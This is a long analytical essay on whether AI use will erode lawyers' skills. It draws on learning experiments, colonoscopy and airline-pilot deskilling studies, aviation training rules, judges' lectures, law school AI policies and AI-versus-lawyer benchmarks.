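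A separate trial gave practising patent lawyers a specialised AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, and trained them to use it. The economist David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose partners included investigators from Google, registered the trial as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Contractor and Reyes summarise the outcome in one sentence, saying that senior lawyers who had used the tool did better afterwards without it, and junior lawyers did not. The juniors did not necessarily get worse. The result suggests that a lawyer needs a good deal of knowledge before she can learn from an AI's draft, perhaps because she has to recognise what is good about it. If the result holds up, it supports training people without AI early and giving them AI later.

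### No AI, or AI that withholds the answer

The Turkish experiment offers an alternative to Lord Sales's protected training, since pupils whose chatbot withheld the answers did as well in the exam as those who had no AI. People who want to teach lawyers with AI can fairly cite this result. However, this tutoring version of the chatbot taught pupils no more than books did, even though it more than doubled their practice scores. Withholding the answers also may not be what prevented the harm, because the tutoring version had the teachers' correct solutions and their notes on common mistakes.

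*One Click Away* reports a similar result from a longer trial, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen pupils practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach and not to give answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research had found for practice on the same site without AI. One likely reason is that the pupils hardly used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but few had a real mathematical conversation with it. Better design may help. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a later experiment in which all the students had the same AI tutor, and those who got a personalised sequence of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam.

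On this evidence, a law school could either ban AI or provide a coaching tool without much fear of harming its students' unaided skill. A ban is simpler, but a coaching tool may help students who would otherwise be stuck. A law firm has less choice. The Turkish teachers could give the chatbot a correct solution to every problem because they had set the problems, but nobody has a model answer to a client's new dispute. A coaching tool could still ask a trainee useful questions about the dispute, but it would have to work out the answer itself and then withhold it from a trainee whose employer is waiting for it.

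Both policies are hard to enforce. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, roughly a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, roughly a quarter did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment service and check screen recordings. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff watched every class. A trainee working alone with a laptop can easily break a ban on AI, or get round a coaching tool by opening an ordinary chatbot. Whichever policy a law school or firm adopts, it will need some tests without AI to know whether the policy is working. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, drew a similar lesson from the records of 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025. Two people can produce equally good work with AI while only one of them is building skill, and Yao's results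 suggest that tests without AI can tell them apart. Yao observed what people chose to do rather than assigning it, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

The experiments support a narrower version of Lord Sales's claim. People tend not to acquire a skill when AI performs the task that would have taught it, but they can learn well when AI explains and leaves the task to them. A trainee would therefore sort cases and make a first attempt at an argument without AI, but could ask it what an unfamiliar doctrine means. The evidence is moderately good for mathematics and programming but weak for law, where the only trial of students' later unaided work found no harm.

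Most of these experiments measured learning over an hour or a week, but Lord Sales is worried about the effects over a decade. Small losses could add up over hundreds of tasks, or they could fade as people notice the gaps in their learning and fill them. Even the two-year trial in Tennessee followed schoolchildren who barely used the AI. None of the experiments compared how well people trained with and without AI supervise its legal work. To test this, researchers would have to give both kinds of lawyer a memo like the one the café owner's solicitor received, in which every statement is true, and count how many of each ask whether the café owner had set the builder a final deadline.

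## Doctors and pilots: how unaided skill is lost and kept

The experiments on learners studied people who had not yet acquired a skill. Lord Sales also worried that people who already have a skill, such as judges, would lose it. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some doctors now use it every day, so researchers have been able to test both groups without it. Aviation regulators also require pilots to practise for automation failures, which is probably the closest existing equivalent to protected training.

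### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to examine the bowel, and looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything in the camera's video that looks like a growth. Clinics judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

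Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software at the end of 2021. As part of a wider trial, the centres then had the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers first compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its true size could be anywhere from about two to ten points.

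The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers (Fortune, 2025). He and his colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of skill. It is also a more plausible explanation, because doctors who had been practising for 28 years on average are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

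The study was not a randomised comparison, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the procedure, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres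 where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those early figures were partly due to luck.

The doctors' results with AI make the fall harder to interpret. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the software, compared with 28.4% before they had it. In randomised trials, such software usually raises the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, that would also have lowered the rates both with and without the software.

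In its section on skill retention, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since failed to find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences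 between the patients.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers an explanation for the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may be real but temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, since they did no better with it than without it. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps, which might be the ones an inattentive doctor misses. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. With only six experienced doctors, the Norwegian results cannot rule out a decline of around five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

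Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

The evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors is therefore weak, and it suggests lapses of attention. Training without AI early in a career would probably do little to prevent them. A partner who reviews AI memos all week may read a trainee's unaided memo less closely on Friday, even if she trained without AI. The studies also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is only part of what they would need to correct an AI system.

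### Bainbridge on taking over from a machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more lasting problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. She observed that engineers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate.

The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because something has already gone wrong. It requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. His knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

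She also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never develop those skills. Lord Sales has the same worry about lawyers.

Bainbridge was even less hopeful about monitoring. Experiments had shown that people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A lawyer could just as easily sign a form certifying fifty citations without paying attention to them. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for overruling it.

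That last objection also applies to lawyers, but less strongly. Bainbridge was thinking of computers that act faster than anyone can follow. A solicitor can take an afternoon to read the cases behind an AI memo, so she can check its reasoning even if she could not have produced it as quickly.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they must provide simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Lord Sales reasons similarly when he predicts that there will be fewer lawyers and that more will be spent on each. But Bainbridge mostly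 reasoned from earlier studies, and she had no measurements of what happens to people after years of working with a reliable machine.

### What airline pilots forgot

Researchers at NASA and two Californian universities later made such measurements. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), they put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

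The 16 pilots were a little rusty but could still read the instruments and work the controls well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

Navigation was much worse. The flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each stage of the route. When the pilots had to do this themselves, all but one made a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, and three went below the minimum safe height for the approach. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were, consult the chart and work out what came next.

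The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and gave the pilots false instrument readings. When a pilot's altimeter went wrong, all 16 said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft come close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. The senior associate in *Cork v Smith* made a similar mistake to the five pilots when she did not look up a rule she had reason to doubt.

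Casner and colleagues inferred the decline from what the pilots said about their early training, because they had not tested the same pilots before their years with automation. A 1971 experiment they describe supports the inference. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had lost a good deal of their ability to remember procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations.

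Legal work is almost entirely thinking, so these results are discouraging for lawyers. They also show a weakness in any plan that focuses on the early years. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots had practised navigation thoroughly as students, and most still made serious mistakes after years of leaving it to a computer. If legal judgement fades in the same way, a lawyer who trains without AI until 25 may have lost much of the benefit by 45. Early training still matters, because Casner and colleagues expected occasional practice to preserve handling skills only in pilots who had first learned them well.

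Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle little beyond those. With so few pilots, the test could also have missed a modest benefit from this training.

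Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if their thoughts drift. But inattentive people may simply make more mistakes, whatever they did in earlier years. If the researchers are right, a lawyer could keep much of their skill by reviewing AI work attentively, without having to stop using AI.

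### What regulators require and what they only advise

Airline pilots in the UK must keep proving that they can cope when things go wrong. *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, a legal rule published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), requires them to pass a proficiency check, which normally stays valid for six months, and a line check, which stays valid for a year. They must also train in a simulator or an aircraft at least once a year.

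Under the UK CAA's guidance on meeting that rule, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, the pilot should deal with an engine failure during take-off, abandon a landing at the last moment and land with an engine out in the proficiency check. A qualified examiner conducts the check, usually in a simulator because failing an engine in a real aircraft would be too dangerous. Over three years, training should cover every major failure of the aircraft's systems. For the line check, a captain nominated by the airline watches the pilot on an ordinary flight. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* explains that line checks test whether a pilot works well under normal conditions, while the other checks mainly prepare pilots for emergencies.

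None of this sets a minimum amount of flying by hand. In the United States, airlines must train pilots to perform certain manoeuvres manually, including recovery from a stall and flight without reliable airspeed readings. Almost every pilot in the NASA simulator struggled with unreliable airspeed readings. Beyond that required training, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly gives advice. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency still lists as active, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly entire flights. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on the weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

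The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence for them. It also warns that many required hand-flying exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as asking a pilot to fly the last 20 miles to a runway by eye without the usual automatic aids. This advice fits what Casner and colleagues suspected about rehearsing familiar faults.

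European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but none of its recommendations is mandatory. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, to use flight data to check whether manual flying makes their pilots less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

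So aviation supports the claim that required practice preserves skill, but less firmly than its reputation suggests. Regulators agree that pilots need practice, and the FAA bases its advice on extensive study of accidents and incidents. But these documents report no trial comparing pilots with more and less manual practice. The FAA's reluctance to set quotas also suggests that nobody knows how much practice is enough, so aviation cannot supply the figure that Lord Sales left out.

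### How legal work differs

Pilots find out about many of their mistakes almost immediately, because an alarm sounds or the aircraft leaves its course. A missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, but a clinic can still see within months that a doctor's detection rate has dropped. Lawyers often get neither kind of feedback, especially when they overlook an argument and nobody else notices.

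A law firm could try to measure its own detection rate for bulk work, for example by recording how often reviewers find a fault in leases drafted by AI. But the rate would fall if either the reviewers got worse or the AI got better. To tell these apart, the firm would need a seeded-error test, in which it plants mistakes in some drafts and counts how many each reviewer finds. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a working system, because operators would stop trusting it, so the firm should keep drafts with planted mistakes separate from its clients' work.

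Lawyers have nothing as realistic as a flight simulator, which responds to everything the pilot does, but they can practise on closed files. A firm can give a lawyer the papers from an old dispute, ask for advice and compare it with what happened. This costs far less than a simulator, but the advice is harder to mark. Examiners largely agree on how a pilot should handle an engine failure, while two good lawyers may disagree about how to run a case, and the one who won may have been lucky. Realism may matter less for lawyers, though. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that only fast, accurate reactions needed an expensive one. A recent European Union regulation is similarly meant to match the simulator to the training task.

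Lawyers can also practise on live work more safely than pilots can. A solicitor can work out her own answer, then read the AI's memo and give the client the better of the two, whereas a pilot cannot fly the same landing both by hand and on autopilot. But practising takes the solicitor more time. A landing by hand takes about as long as an automatic one, so it costs the airline very little, while a solicitor working without AI may spend two days on research that AI would have shortened.

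Enforcement is another large difference. UK airline pilots may not fly passengers without a valid proficiency check, but qualified solicitors and barristers in England and Wales do not have to keep passing general tests of legal skill. A firm that introduced such tests alone would bear a cost that its competitors did not.

Lawyers should find it easier than pilots to keep their skill. A pilot may go through a whole career without losing an engine, so airlines have to create the practice artificially. A lawyer who supervises AI is supposed to exercise judgement in every review. But a review is good practice only if the reviewer thinks for herself. The senior lawyers in *Cork v Smith* did not. The computer science students who only reviewed an AI's changes understood their own code less well than those who did more of the writing.

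Lawyers also seldom have to take over at a moment's notice. Unlike a pilot in flight, a solicitor can usually stop to read the cases overnight and ask a colleague in the morning. She can therefore safely forget many details, as long as she still recognises when she needs to look something up. Barristers have less time when a judge asks them an unexpected question in court.

### What a law firm could copy

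The easiest practice to copy from pilots is a short spell of manual flying during ordinary work. Before opening an AI memo, the reviewer could spend ten minutes writing down which questions will decide the problem and which facts would change the answer. The café owner's solicitor might have written that he needed to know about any final deadline, and would then have noticed that the memo did not mention one. This exercises the kind of thinking the 747 pilots had lost. Drafting the whole memo without AI would exercise it more thoroughly, but a firm could reserve that for quieter weeks and suitable cases, as the FAA recommends for manual flying. Nobody has tested whether ten minutes is enough to preserve a lawyer's judgement.

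A firm could also copy the six-monthly check by having lawyers review memos that are based on closed files and contain planted mistakes. It should vary the mistakes, because if every test contains an invented case, lawyers will become good at finding invented cases, which software can already do. Over three years the tests could cover the main ways legal advice goes wrong, including an overruled judgment, a misread clause, a missed time limit and an overlooked argument.

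The line check may be the most useful part of the system for partners. The partner in *Cork v Smith* might well have passed a test on insolvency law, but he went wrong on an ordinary working day. A colleague from another team who sat beside him for an afternoon would have been more likely than an examiner to notice that he approved letters without opening the sources behind them. Some people are more careful when watched, so the firm could also check records of which sources its reviewers had opened.

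A firm would find it harder to copy the consequence of failing. It could bar a partner from approving AI work until she had retrained and passed another check, without needing a regulator's permission. But partners own the firm and bring in its clients, so their colleagues may be reluctant to enforce the rule against them.

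## Sir Geoffrey Vos's case for teaching lawyers with AI

Sir Geoffrey Vos expects lawyers to spend much of their time helping people to understand and accept what AI has told them. This job differs from that of pilots, who practise flying by hand because they may have to take over from the autopilot. Vos was Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, when he set out this view in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), a lecture to law teachers at the University of Exeter on 16 April. He was due to retire on 31 October, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*. His successor, Sir Colin Birss, calls the judiciary's approach to AI "cautious but positive" (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

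### Courts and lawyers in 15 to 20 years

Vos thinks that within 15 to 20 years machines will at least inform routine judicial decisions, and may direct them. He expects the machines to be as reliable as human judges, and far quicker and cheaper. At first courts would use them only if both sides agreed, but he thinks agreement will soon become routine. One of his examples is compensation for personal injury. If a driver admits knocking over a cyclist and breaking her wrist, the court has to decide how much she should receive, largely by looking at awards for similar injuries. The cyclist and the driver's insurer might both prefer to get an answer in minutes than wait until next year for a hearing.

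Human judges would still have the final say on the most difficult and consequential cases, and would develop the law as society changes. Vos also thinks people will need lawyers "as much, if not more", because a person takes much longer to accept a decision than a machine takes to produce it. He said that clients already arrive with an answer from AI, ask a lawyer to confirm it and expect to pay less. He said firms are recruiting fewer people as a result, but gave no figures. Those they do recruit need to be good with technology or at guiding clients.

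A client who wants a lawyer to confirm an AI's answer is asking for the check Lord Sales described. If the café owner brings her solicitor an AI memo that leaves out the final deadline, the solicitor has to notice the omission before a clear explanation of the memo can help her. So the lawyers Vos has in mind need much the same skill as Lord Sales's supervisors, even if they spend more time talking to clients.

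### What he would teach

Vos would keep the basic subjects of a law degree, including contract, crime, property and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). He said lawyers will need them to explain what AI produces. He expects legal research to take less of a lawyer's time, but thinks legal analysis and strategy will remain.

Vos would teach ethics differently and make data protection and security compulsory. Students would also learn to spot AI fakes and false claims that genuine material is fake. For instance, a landlord might claim that AI generated a tenant's real recording of him making threats. Others have suggested that lawyers will need to learn coding and quantum computing, but Vos said he was reconsidering his thoughts on this.

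Sir Geoffrey devoted two sentences to Lord Sales's main worry. He accepted that it will be "hard to train lawyers in these analytical skills" when AI does much of the underlying work, then said he was sure "we will find ways around that problem". He did not name any, or say when students should start using AI or how much of their work they should do with it. He mainly argued that lawyers will practise with AI and that their education must prepare them for it, which is compatible with teaching them without AI for a time.

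### Public confidence

Vos made a stronger case for adopting AI in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), which he gave in Sydney on 18 August. He said that lawyers and judges have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace" it. Litigants already put their problems to an AI system before they contact a lawyer. If lawyers resist the same tools, they will seem to be protecting their income, and people will trust them less. In the end the justice system could become irrelevant to the people it serves, which Vos considers the greatest possible threat to the rule of law.

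Vos had little patience with the argument that lawyers should avoid AI because it invents cases. He said that lawyers are responsible for false material whether it came from a pupil or a machine, and that nobody should use an AI's work without checking it. The High Court took the same position in *Ayinde*. In an earlier lecture, which Canadian Lawyer reported, he predicted that invented cases would very likely soon be "things of the past". Even if he is right, lawyers will still have to check for arguments the AI has left out.

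Vos offered no evidence about what the public thinks of lawyers who avoid AI. He reported that judges find many documents from people without lawyers better now that they use AI. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, has told peers much the same thing, according to Solicitor News' *Judges find AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person more helpful*. This supports his claim that AI is useful, but his argument about confidence concerns how lawyers serve clients and has little bearing on how they should learn. Airlines use autopilots, and passengers have no reason to think less of an airline because its pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. A firm could likewise use AI for every client and still give its trainees exercises without it.

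The argument is stronger against work on live cases without AI. Vos chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published a statement in July 2026 on legal liability for harm caused by AI. The statement also covers when professionals will be liable for *not* using AI to protect a client's interests. If courts start to impose that liability, a firm that lets a trainee research a client's problem without AI will also want to run the question through an AI system before advising the client. The trainee could still do the research first, but the firm would be paying for the work twice.

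Baroness Carr also called for more AI training and support for lawyers, especially trainees and others early in their careers, in her *Mansion House speech by the Lady Chief Justice* (2025), less than a month after the *Ayinde* ruling. She wanted them to be able to use AI "circumspectly and usefully". Lord Sales could accept that, because trainees have usually finished their academic study of law. A student could learn law without AI and then be trained to use it at work.

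Her account of what AI is for is harder to reconcile with Lord Sales's. She told peers that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art". That division of labour is sensible for a judge with decades of experience, but Lord Sales's point is that young lawyers learn to do the skilled work partly by doing the routine work.

### Where Vos and Lord Sales disagree

| Question | Lord Sales | Vos |
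|---|---|---|
| Will AI take over junior work? | Yes, more and more of it | Yes, much of the research and groundwork |
| Will the profession need fewer lawyers? | Perhaps far fewer for the same amount of work | No, at least as many |
| Must a human check AI output? | Yes | Yes, but he doubts that judges will keep doing it properly |
| What will lawyers contribute? | The judgement to question and control AI | Explanation and guidance, and argument before human judges |
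| Can new lawyers still learn to analyse? | Only if the profession protects and pays for their training | It will be hard, but people will find ways |
| How much training should be without AI? | Some parts, with no amount given | Not stated |
| When should students start using AI? | Not stated | Not stated |

Lord Sales and Vos could both be right about how many lawyers will be needed. Lord Sales was talking about the lawyers needed for a fixed amount of legal work, whereas Vos said that the amount is growing because people are using AI to bring more claims in the county courts. If each case takes half the labour but there are twice as many cases, the total labour stays the same.

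Vos and Lord Sales are also fairly close on AI judges. Both would let people agree to have a machine decide some disputes. Lord Sales went a little further, Hilborne reported, and suggested that AI might make the first decision in fields such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. Vos doubts that an AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, but the human court in Lord Sales's model might satisfy that requirement.

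Lord Sales and Vos differ most clearly over whether the loss of training needs a plan. Lord Sales thinks that unless the profession acts, it will run out of people who can check AI. Vos sees the same difficulty but trusts teachers to solve it. Nothing in either of his lectures supports that confidence, and he told the law teachers that his look at their subject was "inexpert".

But Vos also raised a problem that Lord Sales's proposal would not solve. He asked his Sydney audience to imagine a judge who had to approve 1,000 machine recommendations, and predicted that the judge would approve them because of pressure of time and money. Even if checkers keep the skill that Lord Sales fears they will lose, Vos fears they will not have time to use it. If courts and firms allow two minutes for each check, extra years of training without AI will achieve very little.

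### What law schools have chosen

Law schools have to decide when students may use AI, because they must tell them the rules. In the United States, law is usually a three-year postgraduate degree. First-year students at the University of Chicago may not use AI in their legal research and writing course in the autumn, while they learn the basics, but may use it from the winter onwards with guidance from their teachers, according to the university's *Law School updates curriculum to prepare UChicago students for AI era*. They must also complete short modules on what AI can do and which tools suit legal work.

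Later courses at Chicago differ on whether students may use AI. Joan Neal bans it from her contract-drafting course because students who have never drafted a contract cannot tell whether an AI's draft is any good. Mark Templeton lets students in his environmental law clinic use it for research and for parts of their court documents. They must disclose when they used it so that he can discuss the quality of its output with them.

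In autumn 2026 the school went further and began a trial ban on laptops, tablets and phones in its core first-year classes (LawNext, *UChicago Law Bans Laptops From 1L Classrooms*, 2026). Students must also sit exams in class without internet access, electronic files or apps, according to the ABA Journal. The trial is too recent to show whether students learn more.

Case Western Reserve University in Ohio made AI training compulsory for first-year law students in 2025. In February 2026 it added a requirement that each student design and build a piece of legal technology, according to the National Law Review's *Case Western Reserve University Becomes First Law School to Require Every 1L* (2026). One student, Aabid Shivji, told the university that the training felt more like learning "a practical job tool" than learning law. He had already used some of it for legal research on a work placement.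 His account suggests that the training is useful preparation for work, but it is one student's impression and does not show how well he would research or reason without AI.

These two schools both teach every first-year student about AI, so they differ less than a ban and a requirement might suggest. A school can also make AI compulsory later in the degree. UC Law San Francisco's *UC Law SF will require AI-enabled lawyering lab for all JD students* (2026) announces a compulsory six-session course that students will take in their second year.

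University College London's law faculty has used assessment instead. According to Legal Futures' *Law school sets minimum "secure" assessments to combat GenAI*, it assesses between 50% and 100% of every undergraduate and postgraduate module "securely", for example in an exam room, so that AI cannot replace the skill or knowledge being tested.

### Unaided first, or AI from the start

The best reason to begin without AI is that students cannot judge an argument until they know what a good one looks like. UC Berkeley's law school gave this reason for its new policy in an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026). Since summer 2026, the school has banned AI from almost all work submitted for credit, even for correcting grammar, though students may use it to find sources. They can also use it as a tutor outside their assignments, according to Semafor's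 *UC Berkeley bans AI use for law students*. The trial with patent lawyers also supports beginning without AI, since senior lawyers learned from working with it and juniors did not.

Seth Chandler, a law professor in Houston, called the Berkeley policy "awful" and urged other schools not to copy it. The most serious practical problem with any such ban is enforcement. The dean of the University of Texas law school, who also wants students to do the hard work themselves first, told his staff in a memo that class time is the only setting where a teacher can be certain students are learning without AI (Bloomberg Law, *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026). Under a ban, honest students work unaided while others use AI in secret, with no teacher to show them where it went wrong. Exams without AI catch some of this, but a three-hour exam cannot test whether a student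 will keep searching for two days.

People who would start with AI can cite *Cork v Smith*, where the senior lawyers had plenty of legal knowledge but didn't check. A student who hands in an AI memo in her first term and hears a teacher explain its faults may become permanently suspicious of fluent answers, without harm to any client. As Lord Sales wants, she would be making bad points and learning why they are bad, although the points would come from the AI.

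However, she would see the faults only because the teacher showed them to her. She has to know some law to find others on her own. She can also learn to use AI later without losing much, because it does not take long to teach. San Francisco's course lasts six sessions, and today's tools will have changed by the time a new student qualifies. Legal analysis takes years to learn and goes out of date much more slowly. A short period without AI at the start is therefore safer, provided students can still ask AI to explain things, which often helped learners in the experiments. The case for a longer period is weaker, since the Minnesota law students who used AI for their first memo did no worse afterwards without it.

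The Boeing 747 pilots' mistakes in navigation suggest that how often lawyers work without AI may matter more than whether they start that way. Chicago's rule for legal writing lasts one term. University College London tests students without AI in every module, but only until they graduate, and Lord Sales's expert cadre would supervise AI for decades after that.

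## Richard Susskind's objection: whether human judgement will be needed

Lord Sales assumes that lawyers will still need the skills to "interrogate and control AI output" (quoted by Hilborne). Richard Susskind, a professor who has written about technology and law for 45 years, predicts that by the early 2030s most legal AI systems will need no human supervision, and that a human check "will more likely diminish than improve performance". If he is right, lawyers who start training now will be ready to supervise AI several years after most legal AI systems stop needing it.

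### Susskind's argument

Susskind made the prediction in a new opening chapter for the 30th anniversary edition of his book *The Future of Law*. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes the chapter at length. The argument builds on his older claim, reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, that clients do not want lawyers, only the results lawyers bring, and will switch to technology once it produces better or cheaper results.

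Susskind thinks lawyers confuse a process with an outcome when they reply, as they usually do, that no machine can exercise judgement. He says judgement is the process people use to manage uncertainty, as when a barrister advises a client to settle without knowing what the judge would decide. On this view, asking whether a machine has judgement is like asking whether submarines can swim, when all that matters is whether they get across the water. People should instead ask whether machines can handle uncertainty. Susskind thinks they plainly can, because they have learned from enormous amounts of data while each lawyer has only a small store of personal experience, and he concludes that the objection "falls away".

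Susskind allows for some exceptions. People might still want the best lawyers in critical situations, and humans might keep their role in criminal law because society values their involvement for its own sake. Lord Sales also set serious criminal cases apart when he discussed AI decision-makers.

Susskind is right that a client with good advice has little reason to care how it was produced. But his argument shows only that a machine could do without judgement. Whether AI handles legal uncertainty *well* would have to be measured. He also assumes that people can recognise a good outcome. Everyone can see whether a submarine has reached port, but a café owner who loses her case because a memo left out the builder's final deadline may never learn that she could have won. His date of the early 2030s is a personal expectation.

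### AI against lawyers

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who did their research by hand. Attorneys at large firms supplied 200 questions on US law, and Vals scored the answers for accuracy, authority and clarity. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the lawyers averaged 69% and all four AI products scored higher. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) adds that the four products finished within four points of each other. But the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, by nine points on average. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) describes these as questions that depended more on context, judgement or the law of several jurisdictions.

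A newer experiment has the advantage of a known right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a clause in each of three real contracts. They described a dispute that the clause would settle and asked readers to work out what the clause provided from the rest of the contract. In one dispute, a client had agreed to pay his lawyers a share of any winnings, then settled the case without telling them. The hidden clause entitled the lawyers to their full fee.

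Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Members of the public averaged 55%. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had typically been in practice for more than 18 years, averaged 59%, and six AI models averaged 88%. Long experience added only four points here, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it to check AI. However, the test used only three contracts, and predicting what the parties wrote is a small part of a lawyer's work. Much of the models' success also came from knowing what contracts usually say, since they still scored 68% without seeing the contract. When the parties had agreed something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, though that was still better than any group of people. A reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the unusual deals.

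*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to judgement. Sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask. They then compared pairs of answers 2,918 times without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students, against 12% of their colleagues'. Sarath Sanga of Yale, one of the researchers, said that AI met the standard by which lawyers judge each other's arguments (Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*). This is good evidence for Susskind, since the professors judged results alone. But a short answer to a student's question does not require anyone to find out the facts of a dispute, such as what happened between a café owner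 and her builder.

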